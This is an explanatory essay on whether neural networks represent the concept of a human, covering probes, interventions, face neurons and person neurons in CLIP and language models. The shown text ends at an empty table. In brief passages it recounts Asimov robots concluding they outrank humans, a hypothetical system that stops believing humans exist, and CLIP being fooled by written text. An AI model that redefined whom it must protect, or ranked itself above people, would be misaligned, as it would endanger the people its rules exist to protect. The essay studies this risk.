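# Do neural networks share a concept of a human? The evidence from their internal representations

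## What it would take for a network to share our concept of a human

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers by running the program on examples and adjusting them to reduce its errors. Chatbots, image classifiers and the vision software of self-driving cars all work this way. Engineers specify how a network learns but have to find out afterwards what it learned, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the workings of trained networks. Researchers have found parts of these networks that respond to human faces, to particular famous people, and to sentences about people as opposed to things. Such findings support the hopeful claim that an AI system picks up the concept of a human being while learning about the world, and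 that its concept matches ours.

Whether a network shares our concept of a human matters because many of the rules people would like an AI to follow mention humans. An instruction to serve or protect humans works only if the system picks out the beings its writer meant. Isaac Asimov built several plots on this weakness. The first of his fictional Laws of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being, and the inhabitants of the planet Solaria get around it by building robots that count only people with a Solarian accent as human. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the same problem for real systems, which is whether our concept of a human being exists anywhere in the system's ontology, meaning the categories it uses to describe the world.

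### Six notions under one word

A concept has an extension, the set of things it applies to, and an intension, the properties a thing must have for the concept to apply. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, illustrates the difference with two examples. One can define "metro" by pointing at every metro system on earth, or "tree" by listing conditions such as having a stem and growing roots. People use "human" with at least six different extensions, depending on the occasion.

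1. *A particular individual.* The extension has one member. A network could recognise ten thousand celebrities one by one and contain nothing that groups them together as people.
2. *Human appearance.* Anything with a human face or body shape belongs here, mannequins and portraits included. A man asleep under a blanket may not.
3. *An acting being.* This is whatever does things on purpose. Ordinary language puts dogs, gods and companies in this group along with people.
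4. *A being with a mind.* The test here is thinking or feeling, which nobody can read off a photograph.
5. *A member of the human species.* Biological descent settles this one.
6. *A person in the moral sense*, to whom others owe consideration for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about what earns a being this standing. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on the possible standing of AI systems, works with an idea from John Rawls: a person has the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of what is good, and exercises both over a complete life. The paper keeps these powers apart from sentience, the capacity to feel, which most participants in the debate about AI take to be what counts.

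An awake adult sitting across the table fits all six notions, as do most people in photographs and news stories, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one notion for evidence about another. Distinguishing them requires cases where some notions apply and others don't.

### Eight cases and three rules

Here are three simple rules that a network might have learned for telling humans apart from everything else. "Looks human" accepts anything shaped like a human body. "Talks and acts" accepts anything that currently uses language and acts on purpose. "Human by descent" accepts any living organism that comes from human parents. These rules correspond roughly to human appearance, acting beings and members of the species.

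We can apply them to eight cases. The last is hypothetical. It is a computer emulation of a person, a program that copies the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and talk as that person did.

| Case | Looks human | Talks and acts | Human by descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking adult | yes | yes | yes |
| Newborn | yes | no | yes |
| Coma patient | yes | no | yes |
| Embryo, first weeks | no | no | yes |
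| Chimpanzee | no | no | no |
| Statue of a person | yes | no | no |
| Chatbot that carries out tasks | no | yes | no |
| Computer emulation of a person | no | yes | no |

A few of the entries are debatable. A lenient version of "looks human" would include the chimpanzee and might include an emulation with a face on a screen. A rule that required purposeful action but not speech would also include the chimpanzee. As written, the three rules all agree on only two of the eight cases, the adult and the chimpanzee. "Looks human" and "human by descent" differ only on the embryo and the statue, while each differs from "talks and acts" on five cases.

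Ordinary data would reveal almost none of this. Suppose a researcher tests the rules on 10,000 short descriptions, half of them about adults working, eating or arguing, and half about furniture, vehicles, buildings and pets. All three rules score 100%. If 20 of the descriptions instead concern sleeping newborns, statues in public squares and the like, a rule that gets all 20 wrong still scores 99.8%. If awkward cases make up a share δ of the data and a rule handles everything else correctly, its accuracy is at least 1 − δ. The six cases on which the rules disagree allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of yes and no, and all 64 get the same score on a test set that contains none of those cases.

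Real networks do rely on the wrong property in this way. Freiesleben cites an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. He also reviews other researchers' work on texture. The typical texture of a sweater predicts sweaters very well, and networks use it to recognize them. People do not, probably because a sweater's shape is easier to see from a distance. In his view, networks learn some concepts that humans have and some that humans lack. A high score on pictures of people therefore doesn't establish that a network shares our concept of a human, so researchers try to find out by examining how the network processes the picture to reach its answer.

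### What researchers can measure inside a network

A network processes its input in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the numbers in the layer before. The pattern of numbers that an input produces is its representation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers and represents each piece of text at each layer with 4,096 numbers. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is one number. A direction is a weighted combination of many activations, much as a final grade combines weighted exam marks.

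To find a direction for some property, researchers commonly train a linear probe. They gather inputs with known labels, such as "human" and "not human", run them through the network, record the activations *h* at one layer, and fit a weight *w* for each. The probe answers "human" when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold *b*:

$$w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d > b$$

In a common variant, the researcher first subtracts the average activation, then converts the sum *z* into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Answering "human" when the probability exceeds one half is still equivalent to comparing the sum with a threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on the method, stresses that a probe is a modest measurement. It does not affect the network's training, and it measures only how well a flat boundary in the space of activations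 separates the classes at that layer.

Whether a probe classes a borderline case as human can depend on where the researcher sets the threshold. Suppose a probe gives adults scores of about 8 and furniture about −8, while a chimpanzee gets 1 and an embryo −2. Any threshold between −7 and 7 separates the adults from the furniture without error. At 0, the chimpanzee counts as human and the embryo does not; at 3, neither counts; at −5, both do. The network does not use this threshold in its computation. If it has its own boundary, that boundary lies where the network's behaviour changes.

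Researchers test how a representation affects a network's behaviour by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes. One technique adds a direction to the activations or subtracts it, then measures the effect on the network's predictions. Freiesleben reports that this technique exposed an image classifier that used gender to recognise aprons, which it associated with women. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets a stricter standard. The intervention should remove the information about the property in every form that later layers could plausibly use, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and make the network do worse at its task. Leaving the rest unchanged is hard because one pattern of activations carries information about many properties at once, so removing "human" may also remove "moving" or "has a name".

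### Five requirements for a shared concept

With these tools on the table, the claim that a network shares our concept of a human breaks down into five requirements:

1. *Encoding.* The network contains a quantity that separates humans from other things.
2. *Use.* The network relies on that quantity to produce its output.
3. *Agreement between networks.* Other networks, trained separately, have the same quantity.
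4. *Matching boundary.* The quantity draws the line where we draw it, unusual cases included.
5. *Stability.* The line stays where it is when the network learns more.

Most experiments test whether a network encodes a concept of a human, whether it uses that concept, or whether different networks agree on it. An instruction to protect humans depends on whether the network draws the boundary of "human" where we do, and whether that concept stays stable. Evidence of encoding, use or agreement doesn't establish either of these.

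Encoding is the easiest requirement to establish, but also the easiest to infer wrongly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a test on networks whose representations contained the feature needed for their main task but lacked the feature that defined a concept. When the two features were uncorrelated in the data, a probe for the concept scored about 50%, no better than chance. As the experimenters strengthened the correlation, the probe's accuracy rose, although the concept was still absent. A probe for "human" could likewise succeed on a network that encoded only "talks". In Freiesleben's example, if basketballs are the only orange things in the data, the direction found for "basketball" may well represent "orange".

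Research on truth shows how completely a probe can fail on cases unlike those it was trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate true statements from false ones, using plain sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on such sentences. The researchers then tested them on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10, the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained on plain sentences worked on negated ones only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes may have picked up surface features of the sentences. Tests on plain sentences alone would have made those probes look like truth detectors. Similarly,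 a probe for "human" that nobody has tested on newborns or statues may not be tracking our concept, even if it passes checks for other faults, such as control tasks with arbitrary labels.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey, notes that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that early work mostly assumed a network uses what a probe finds, and that later studies which intervened on the activations reached conflicting results. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the confusion to the word "representation". Some researchers apply it to any internal state that carries information, others require the information to be in a format that the rest of the system could read,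 and still others require that the system does read it. For example, the signal leaving the retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process it much further before a simple classifier could extract the answer.

An intervention can prove that a network uses a representation, but only for the inputs that the researcher tried. The representation may still differ from our concept, as when the husky classifier used snow. A car that brakes for anything of human shape relies on "looks human", and erasing that quantity would make it miss pedestrians. That result would not show whether the car's network shares our concept of a human when applied to the embryo or the emulation.

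Baker and colleagues give a version of this problem from neuroscience. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose the brain's face area responded to those outlets exactly as it does to faces. Judged by its responses alone, the area would represent "faces or face-like objects", and it would always be right. We can say that it mistakes an outlet for a face only by considering a task the area serves, such as identifying other humans. Harding builds this possibility of error into her account of representation, in which a state represents a property only if it could in principle misrepresent it. So when the car brakes for a statue, it has either applied "looks human" correctly or made an error about humans, and measuring its activations will not settle which. The answer depends on the standard we hold the car to. For an instruction about humans, that standard is whatever the person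 giving the instruction meant.

Two networks can agree with each other without sharing our concept of a human. A copy of a network agrees perfectly with the original, whichever of the three rules they follow. Networks trained separately on similar data are more independent, but both have still seen few embryos and many waking adults. Representational similarity analysis, a common way to compare two networks, gives both the same inputs, measures how far apart each network places every pair, and checks whether the two sets of distances line up. If the inputs include no disputed cases, the result doesn't show whether the networks agree on them. Some researchers expect many kinds of learner to settle on the same summaries of the world because of how the world is structured, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. Even if they are right, the shared summary might be "looks human" rather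 than our concept of a human.

Checking whether the boundary matches ours therefore takes a separate test that includes disputed cases. For some of these, people disagree with each other, so there may be no shared boundary to match. Whether "human" in the sense that matters for protection covers an embryo is a standing moral dispute, and nobody has had to decide about emulations. But almost anyone who tells a machine to protect humans means to include newborns and coma patients, and "talks and acts" excludes both while keeping its near-perfect score. A reasonable reading of the requirement is that the network should match our judgment where we agree and should not quietly settle the question where we don't.

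A measurement made today cannot establish that a network's concept will remain stable. There is evidence that later training can rearrange a network's categories, though again the evidence is for truth and not for "human". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares language models before and after the additional training that turns them into chat assistants. Before that training, probes for ordinary kinds of truth carried over fairly well to sycophantic lying, where a speaker says something false to please. Afterwards they carried over much less well, and the directions for the two had moved apart, although the training was not intended to change how the models represent truth.

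A category can also shift through reasoning. In another of Asimov's stories, engineers ask two robots to work out which humans they should obey. The robots decide to obey those who are rational and principled, regardless of physical differences, and conclude that they themselves rank highest. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a real-world counterpart, in which engineers make a system safe but it later stops believing that human beings exist. The paper leaves open how serious this problem will be, but suggests that perceptual categories, including people, will drift little as systems become more advanced, because there may be no better way to identify dogs, for example, than by the features humans already use.

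That argument has some force, but it assumes a system that already reliably picks out what the human concept picks out, so it still requires a matching boundary. It also concerns things we can recognise by looking, so it applies far better to human appearance than to minds or moral standing.

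## Units that detect human faces and bodies

Much of the early evidence that networks can form categories without labels concerns human appearance, especially faces. Neuroscientists had already recorded cells in monkeys' brains that respond more to faces than to other things. Computer scientists wondered whether an artificial network could develop a similar unit from unlabeled pictures.

### A face neuron from unlabelled video

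Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network on 10 million still frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to encode each image and reconstruct it from the code. A second term in its training objective encouraged neurons to group similar features. Neither term was specific to faces, and a standard face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of 100,000 patches sampled from the frames. The network had a billion adjustable weights, which was very large for the time, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

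The researchers then searched for a single neuron that could detect faces. Their test set held 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random objects. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from objects. They did the same with images of human bodies, and ran the same kind of search on simpler detectors for comparison.

| Detector | Faces | Human bodies |
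|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image templates | 74.0% | 68.1% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 76.7% |

The best face neuron makes about half as many errors as someone who always answers "no". Choosing the neuron and its threshold on the same images used to score it inflates its accuracy a little, but the same search found no neuron above 67.0% accuracy in the untrained network, so training accounts for most of the gain. The neuron also kept responding when the researchers enlarged a face or turned the head, although they checked this on only ten faces.

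The test pictures for bodies came from a benchmark for detecting pedestrians, so they showed people out in the street, and a neuron tuned to upright shapes would do well on them. The result is weak evidence of how the neuron would respond to someone lying in bed. Humans were also not a special case for the network, since another of its neurons picked out cat faces with 74.8% accuracy, and cats, like people, are common on YouTube.

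When Le and colleagues retrained the network without the frames in which a face detector had found a face, the best neuron reached only 72.5%, slightly worse than the best template. So in this network, the face neuron came from seeing faces. The researchers suggest that a baby could in principle learn to group faces the same way, by seeing many of them, without guidance or reward. The neuron is a very clear example of encoding, the first of the five requirements, but the experiment did not test whether the network used it for anything.

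Networks trained on labelled images also develop face units, even when none of the labels is for faces. For years, the standard training set for image classifiers was a set of photographs from ImageNet, a larger collection, sorted into 1,000 classes. Only three of those classes are kinds of person (baseball player, groom and scuba diver), while more than a hundred are breeds of dog. Yet Inception v1, a classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, has a unit (number 483) that responds to faces. People wear, hold or stand next to many of the objects in the other classes, so detecting a face probably helps the network identify what else is in the picture.

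In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) call unit 483 a generic person detector, but they report that it does not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The name is therefore too broad, since any viewer would take a pencil portrait for a picture of a person. Some neurons in CLIP, a later family of models trained on images with captions, do respond to a particular person in photographs, drawings and writing. Unit 483's weak response to drawings is more likely due to their lack of the shading and skin texture it relies on than to the fact that a drawing isn't a human being, since a photograph isn't one either.

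### Face units in networks that have never seen a face

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found face units in networks that had never been trained, which weakens the case that such units are the beginnings of a concept of people. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that passes a picture through five layers of small filters before classifying it. They set all the filters at random and showed the network greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs.

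Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last filter layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. At the significance threshold of p < 0.001, chance alone would produce about 43 at most. The face units also responded more strongly to new sets of faces, which weren't used to select them, than to other pictures. They responded much less to scrambled faces, which keep the eyes and mouth but lose the arrangement, so they weren't simply eye detectors. A simple classifier given only the activations of the face units could tell faces from objects almost as well as one given the whole layer.

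Baek and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of faces. Some objects have a plain, distinctive layout, so pictures of them produce similar activations even in a random network, and some units happen to respond to those pictures. If this is right, other simple objects should have selective units too. The researchers found such units for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including a flower called the gazania, and the more tightly a class's activations clustered, the more units it had (a correlation of 0.59). Among the units they analysed in detail, 465 preferred faces, 772 preferred horns and only 7 preferred hands. The number of selective units is therefore a poor measure of whether a network has a concept, since it would imply that a random network has a better concept of horns than of people, and that it understands faces but not hands.

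Recognising whose face it is from a new angle is much harder than detecting a face, and the random features of an untrained network are of limited use for it. *Challenging the Classical View*, a study of how networks recognise identity and expression, trained a classifier on an untrained network's features using two views of each face, then tested it on a third. Accuracy was about 16% for expressions, which is close to chance, and between 6% and 14% for identities.

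Training can make face units more or less selective, depending on the task. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on three sets of pictures. When they added faces as a separate class, the remaining face units became more selective than those in the random network. The units became less selective when the network was trained on 500 classes without recognisable faces, or on ordinary ImageNet, which contains many faces but has no face class. Exposure to faces was enough to produce a face detector in the YouTube network, which had to reconstruct everything in the frame, whereas a classifier has to keep only the information that helps it choose among its labels.

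In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived of Face Experience*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied a network trained on varied pictures without faces. Software and then two human raters searched the 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures for faces of humans or other primates, and for cartoons, artworks and artefacts with human features. The researchers discarded every picture that either rater flagged, dropped the categories left too small, and trained an AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 pictures.

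To test the deprived network, the researchers kept its filter layers and trained a new classifier on top of them, using 70 pictures from each of 205 categories, one of which was faces. They also trained a second classifier to tell 133 people apart. They did the same with an ordinary AlexNet and looked for channels (sets of units that share one filter) that responded more to faces than to any other category.

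| Measure | No faces in training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Telling faces from objects | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Telling 133 people apart | 69.3% | 65.9% |
| Face-selective channels | 2 | 4 |
| Response to faces ÷ response to next-best category | 1.29 | 3.63 |
| Stronger response to upright than to inverted faces | no | yes |

The deprived network did slightly worse at detecting faces and slightly better at telling people apart. Xu and colleagues explain both results by the way it represents faces. The ordinary network represents faces close together and away from objects, which makes faces easier to detect but individuals harder to distinguish. In the deprived network, faces lie further from one another and closer to objects such as bowling pins. The deprived network also had no preference for upright faces, which fits this explanation because people process inverted faces more like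 objects, part by part. Five more deprived networks each developed one or two weakly selective channels, and a newer design, ResNet-18, gave similar accuracies.

The 86.5% result is consistent with the YouTube experiment, where removing faces reduced the best neuron's performance to that of a template. Le and colleagues tested each neuron alone, while Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on 70 labelled faces to combine 43,264 activations. Features learned from dogs, clocks and teapots were enough for that classifier. The success of such a probe doesn't show that the network itself has a category of faces.

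Findings in monkeys are partly similar. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review of how the brain's visual areas are organised, describes macaques that researchers raised for a year without letting them see a face. The caretakers wore masks, and dividers hid the other monkeys. Brain scans afterwards showed no face areas, although areas for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in the usual places. When the animals later saw faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of other monkeys. Xu and colleagues, discussing this line of work, mention weak and variable responses to faces in the region where face areas normally form. The networks also show a faint preference for faces without experience, which experience then strengthens.

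The remaining possibility is that a network develops parts dedicated to faces when its task requires them. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained to recognise faces, networks trained to recognise objects, and networks trained to do both. The networks trained on one task did poorly at the other. Those trained on both developed separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in their design required this. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages stayed general and only the final ones became dedicated to faces. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, takes the division as a clue that the brain has a separate system for faces because that is the best solution to the problem.

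That may be right, but the finding is about telling individuals apart. Everything in the face-training data is already human, so the task never requires telling humans from non-humans. Dobs and colleagues also found separation, to varying degrees, for other visual categories, so a dedicated system for faces does not show that faces are special.

### What face cells respond to in the brain

Neuroscientists have disputed for years whether the brain's face cells represent faces as a category. If AI systems and primates both develop face units, supporters of a shared concept can argue that both have perhaps arrived at the same category, but only if the brain's face cells do represent one.

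Vinken, Prince and colleagues recorded cells in and around the face areas of macaques' brains while the animals looked at hundreds of ordinary objects (*The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, 2023). Each cell's pattern of responses to the objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. On this view, a face cell responds to a general visual property that faces have in abundance. Ponce, Livingstone and Kreiman (2022) had already noted that face cells respond partly to clocks, fruits and single eyes. They used an algorithm to evolve images that excited the cells as much as possible, then had people judge the images. The results suggested to them that the cells respond to visual features rather than to faces as a meaningful category.

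People sometimes see a face in an object, such as an electrical outlet, because its parts are arranged like one. *When the whole is only the parts* (Sharma, Vinken and Livingstone, 2023) reports that macaque face cells also respond selectively to such objects. But parts of the objects accounted for most of the response, even without the whole arrangement, so the cells and people respond to the same picture for different reasons.

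*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) complicates the general-code view. The researchers showed macaques 1,525 human faces and 1,392 objects and tracked the cells' responses over time. They modelled each cell's response as a weighted sum of image features from AlexNet, so the weights form a direction, like those of a linear probe. If a cell uses one general code, the weights fitted to its responses to faces should point in the same direction as those fitted to its responses to objects.

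Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the directions for faces and for objects agreed, and both pointed towards faces. At around 100 milliseconds, the direction for faces changed within 20 milliseconds, while the direction for objects did not change. In 62% of the cells in one face area, the direction for faces clearly reversed along the main dimensions, and the cells began to track details that distinguish one face from another. So the cells start with a general code that detects faces and then switch to a specialised one that tells faces apart. Vinken and colleagues were therefore right about the early response.

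In monkeys, the specialised code doesn't single out humans. Shi and colleagues tested which pictures triggered the switch to this code. Human and monkey faces did so reliably, dog faces variably and illusory faces more weakly. A human brain might group these faces differently.

Their experiment is also relevant to how researchers label units. Pictures of animal bodies without heads excited the cells more than some faces did, but did not set off the switch. Some degraded faces set it off even though the cells responded to them weakly. Researchers often name a unit in an artificial network by ranking pictures by how strongly the unit responds. Ranking the pictures in this experiment that way would have put headless animals above some faces. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay, who did not take part in the study, argues in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition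 debate* that her field should abandon the idea that each cell has a fixed response to certain stimuli.

AlexNet's units cannot switch in this way because information passes through the network only once, so each unit has a single direction. When Shi and colleagues ran their analysis on those units, the directions for faces and for objects were correlated. Such networks therefore resemble the brain most closely in the first tenth of a second, when the cells are doing something close to face detection.

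### A sign of humans

A face is an excellent sign that a human is present, but its reliability depends on the surroundings, and a unit can detect faces without representing humans. Consider a hypothetical unit that responds to 90% of pictures of people, 90% of pictures of statues and 1% of everything else. In a set of 1,000 street photographs, of which 300 show a person and 2 show a statue, it would respond to about 279, and 97% of those would show a person. In a set of 1,000 photographs from a sculpture museum, with 20 of visitors, 180 of statues and 800 of walls, doors and benches, the same unit would respond to 188, but fewer than 10% of those would show a person because most would show statues.

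Real face units have a similar profile, as far as anyone has tested. Many should respond to a marble head or a rubber mask, because both keep the arrangement of features that a scrambled face loses. To make a training set free of faces, Xu and colleagues had to remove monkeys and cartoons as well as people. Face units also miss people whose faces are hidden, such as someone asleep under a blanket or someone whose back is turned. A body detector would catch some of these cases but would also respond to mannequins. Context would help too. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone, in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, found that such category-selective cells in primates are sensitive to relations between objects that recur in an animal's experience. But contextual cues such as a hat above a collar can also appear on a mannequin.

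People also recognise one another mostly by cues such as faces, so relying on faces doesn't by itself show that a network lacks a concept of a human. But people treat a face as evidence that someone is human, and other evidence can outweigh it. A visitor to a waxworks may greet an attendant, discover that it is wax, and from then on treat it as an object, although its face looks the same as before. To find a similar concept in a network, a researcher would need to identify a quantity that stays high for a person asleep under a blanket, falls for the wax attendant once the picture includes the label on its plinth, and changes the network's output when the researcher alters it. A unit that responds to faces regardless of what else is in the picture doesn't meet these conditions, however accurately it detects faces.

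A network might still pass the test by combining many units, and a face unit could well be one of them. The networks in these experiments (AlexNet, Inception v1 and ResNet-18) are also old, dating from 2012 to 2015. They learned from pictures with at most a class label, which, unlike a caption, does little to connect a face with a name, a biography or anything else that people know about each other.

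## Neurons for particular people in CLIP and later models

The CLIP neurons that respond to one person in photographs, drawings and writing are more abstract than a face detector. A photograph of the actress Halle Berry, for example, shares no visual features with the letters of her name. Neuroscientists found cells of this type in people long before anyone found them in artificial neural networks. But a neuron for one person does not by itself show that a network has a concept of a human in general.

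### Cells for one person in the human brain

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, in eight patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the patients' brains to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. For each picture that produced a response, the researchers then showed three to eight different views of its subject and, in most sessions, the subject's written name.

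They recorded 993 units, each either one cell or a few neighbouring cells whose signals the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same subject: 38 to a person, 6 to a landmark, 5 to an animal and 2 to a food. For the median unit among the 51, a random picture of its subject drew a stronger response than a random other picture about 94% of the time. One cell responded to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to her name, and to her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman.

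Only eight of the 132 units responded to both a subject and its written name. The proportion was higher in a later study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, where 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching name.

One unit responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The two buildings look somewhat alike, so the unit may have responded to their similar appearance. But if it followed what the patient believed, it could misrepresent what the patient saw, and Harding requires that a representation be capable of this kind of error.

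Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each person has a dedicated cell. Eight of the 51 consistent units responded to two different subjects. If each cell responded to only one of all the subjects the patient knew, the researchers would have been extremely unlikely to find that subject in a half-hour session with about 90 pictures. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. The science magazine Nautilus concludes that the cell was responding to Aniston's character in the show rather than to the actress, and mentions other cells that responded to Luke Skywalker or Yoda. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes an Oprah Winfrey cell that responded to her written and spoken name and, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

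### Finding person neurons in CLIP

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar outputs. Goh and colleagues studied only the image network and set aside the agreement between the two networks as an expected result of this training. They call a neuron "multimodal" if it responds to photographs, drawings and pictures of written words. The image network receives only pixels, so it must have learned to recognize written words by their appearance.

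The researchers came across the first such neuron, for Spider-Man, by looking at the dataset images that activated it most. They then examined the last layer of filters in four versions of CLIP, mainly a mid-sized one with about 2,500 neurons in that layer. For each neuron, they looked at the dataset images and the English words, drawn as pictures, that activated it most. They also looked at an artificial image that an algorithm had adjusted to activate the neuron as much as possible.

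The researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, though the researchers could make sense of each. They could not interpret the remaining 6%. The sample covers neurons for every subject, including weather, colours and regions of the world, so the percentages don't show how many neurons are for people.

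The person neurons include ones for Lady Gaga, Hitler and Jesus Christ. The Jesus Christ neuron responds to crosses and crowns of thorns as well as to paintings of him and his written name. The Spider-Man neuron responds to spiders and to villains from the comics.

Other neurons detect traits that many people share, such as gender, age or a moustache. Dozens more respond to emotions. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to the word "joy", and a surprise neuron responds even when most of the face is hidden. CLIP combines these neurons to represent subtler states, so that "bored" is roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy". Goh and colleagues tested the combinations by giving the network a blank image and raising the activation of the main neuron in each combination. The match with the corresponding emotion word improved, which is good evidence that the network uses these neurons.

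Trait and emotion neurons look like better building blocks for a concept of humans than a Lady Gaga neuron, because they apply to strangers. But neither kind is specific to people, since emotion neurons also respond to animals' expressions and gender neurons to things people associate with a gender. Goh and colleagues add that an emotion neuron responds to cues for an emotion, which may not match what anyone in the picture feels.

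### The Donald Trump neuron

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. To learn what the neuron responds to, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations, measured across the dataset, were related to Trump.

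Pictures "related to" Trump include caricatures, effigies and "Make America Great Again" hats, all of which the neuron responds to. The 90% figure covers only the strongest responses, which are rare, and doesn't measure how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses.

A second experiment compared photographs of eleven public figures speaking at microphones. Trump produced the strongest response. Mike Pence, his vice president at the time, and Steve Bannon, his former strategist, produced weaker ones, while photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. consistently produced activations at least four standard deviations below zero. Rainbow flags, the video game Fortnite and musicians such as Eminem also produced strong negative responses. To check part of this pattern, the researchers searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each without looking at their activations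 first. Most of these images produced activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero.

Pence and King are both people standing at a microphone, but the image of Pence raises the Trump neuron's activation while the image of King lowers it. The two men differ in how closely people associate them with Trump. Goh and colleagues therefore think of such neurons as topic features, which respond to things that tend to come up together. They describe the neuron's responses as a landscape of associations, with Trump as "simply the tallest peak". They avoid the term "concept neurons", which neuroscientists have used for similar cells in the brain, because it might lead people to overinterpret the artificial ones.

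Their comparison of written words supports the topic reading. They rendered words as images, recorded the activations each image produced, and looked for the words with the most similar activations. The nearest neighbours of "Jesus" included "Christ", "God", "Bible", "Praise" and "Baptist". A grouping by kind of being would not include a book or an act of worship.

CLIP's ability to read text also makes it easy to fool. It classified a photograph of a chihuahua as a pizza, with 83.7% probability, when the word "pizza" was written over the image eight times. Because of this sensitivity to text, a person neuron can respond to a name on a sheet of paper when nobody is in the picture. That is fine for matching images with captions, since a caption may mention someone who appears only by name, but it would be a serious fault in a system that had to detect whether a person was present.

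Most people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron, for example, helps to represent Mike Pence. Who gets a neuron varies from model to model, and seems to depend on how often a person appears in the training data and how strongly people react to them. Goh and colleagues suspect that training on data from 2016 instead of 2019 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too. The list of person neurons is therefore better evidence about the internet in 2019 than about how CLIP represents human beings.

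### Individuals in language models

The evidence that a network uses a neuron for an individual is stronger in some language models. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for the neuron most closely tied to each of 200 well-known names, using prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump". They scored each neuron by squaring its average activation (relative to unrelated prompts) and dividing by the standard deviation across prompts, which favors neurons that respond both strongly and consistently to a name. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the names.

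The researchers tested whether a neuron mattered by reversing its activation and amplifying it threefold. Doing this to the Barack Obama neuron lowered the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 but barely changed its score for Trump.

They also tried the opposite, replacing the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the activations at X to an average over all the names, then switched on one neuron for the original name. On 109 questions the model could answer with the real name, a correct answer was among its top five guesses 63.3% of the time. The figure was 1.8% with the average alone or with a neuron for another name. The researchers picked the best activation strength for each name, so 63.3% is probably somewhat inflated.

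Misspellings of Obama's name mostly led to the same neuron, and "Paris" led to the same neuron in several scripts. The neurons therefore represent more than a string of letters. Most also survived the training that turned the model into a chat assistant, with 190 of the 200 names keeping the same top neuron. But the results were much weaker outside Alibaba's models:

| Model | Names whose neuron passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of those, names that also passed the activation test |
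|---|---|---|
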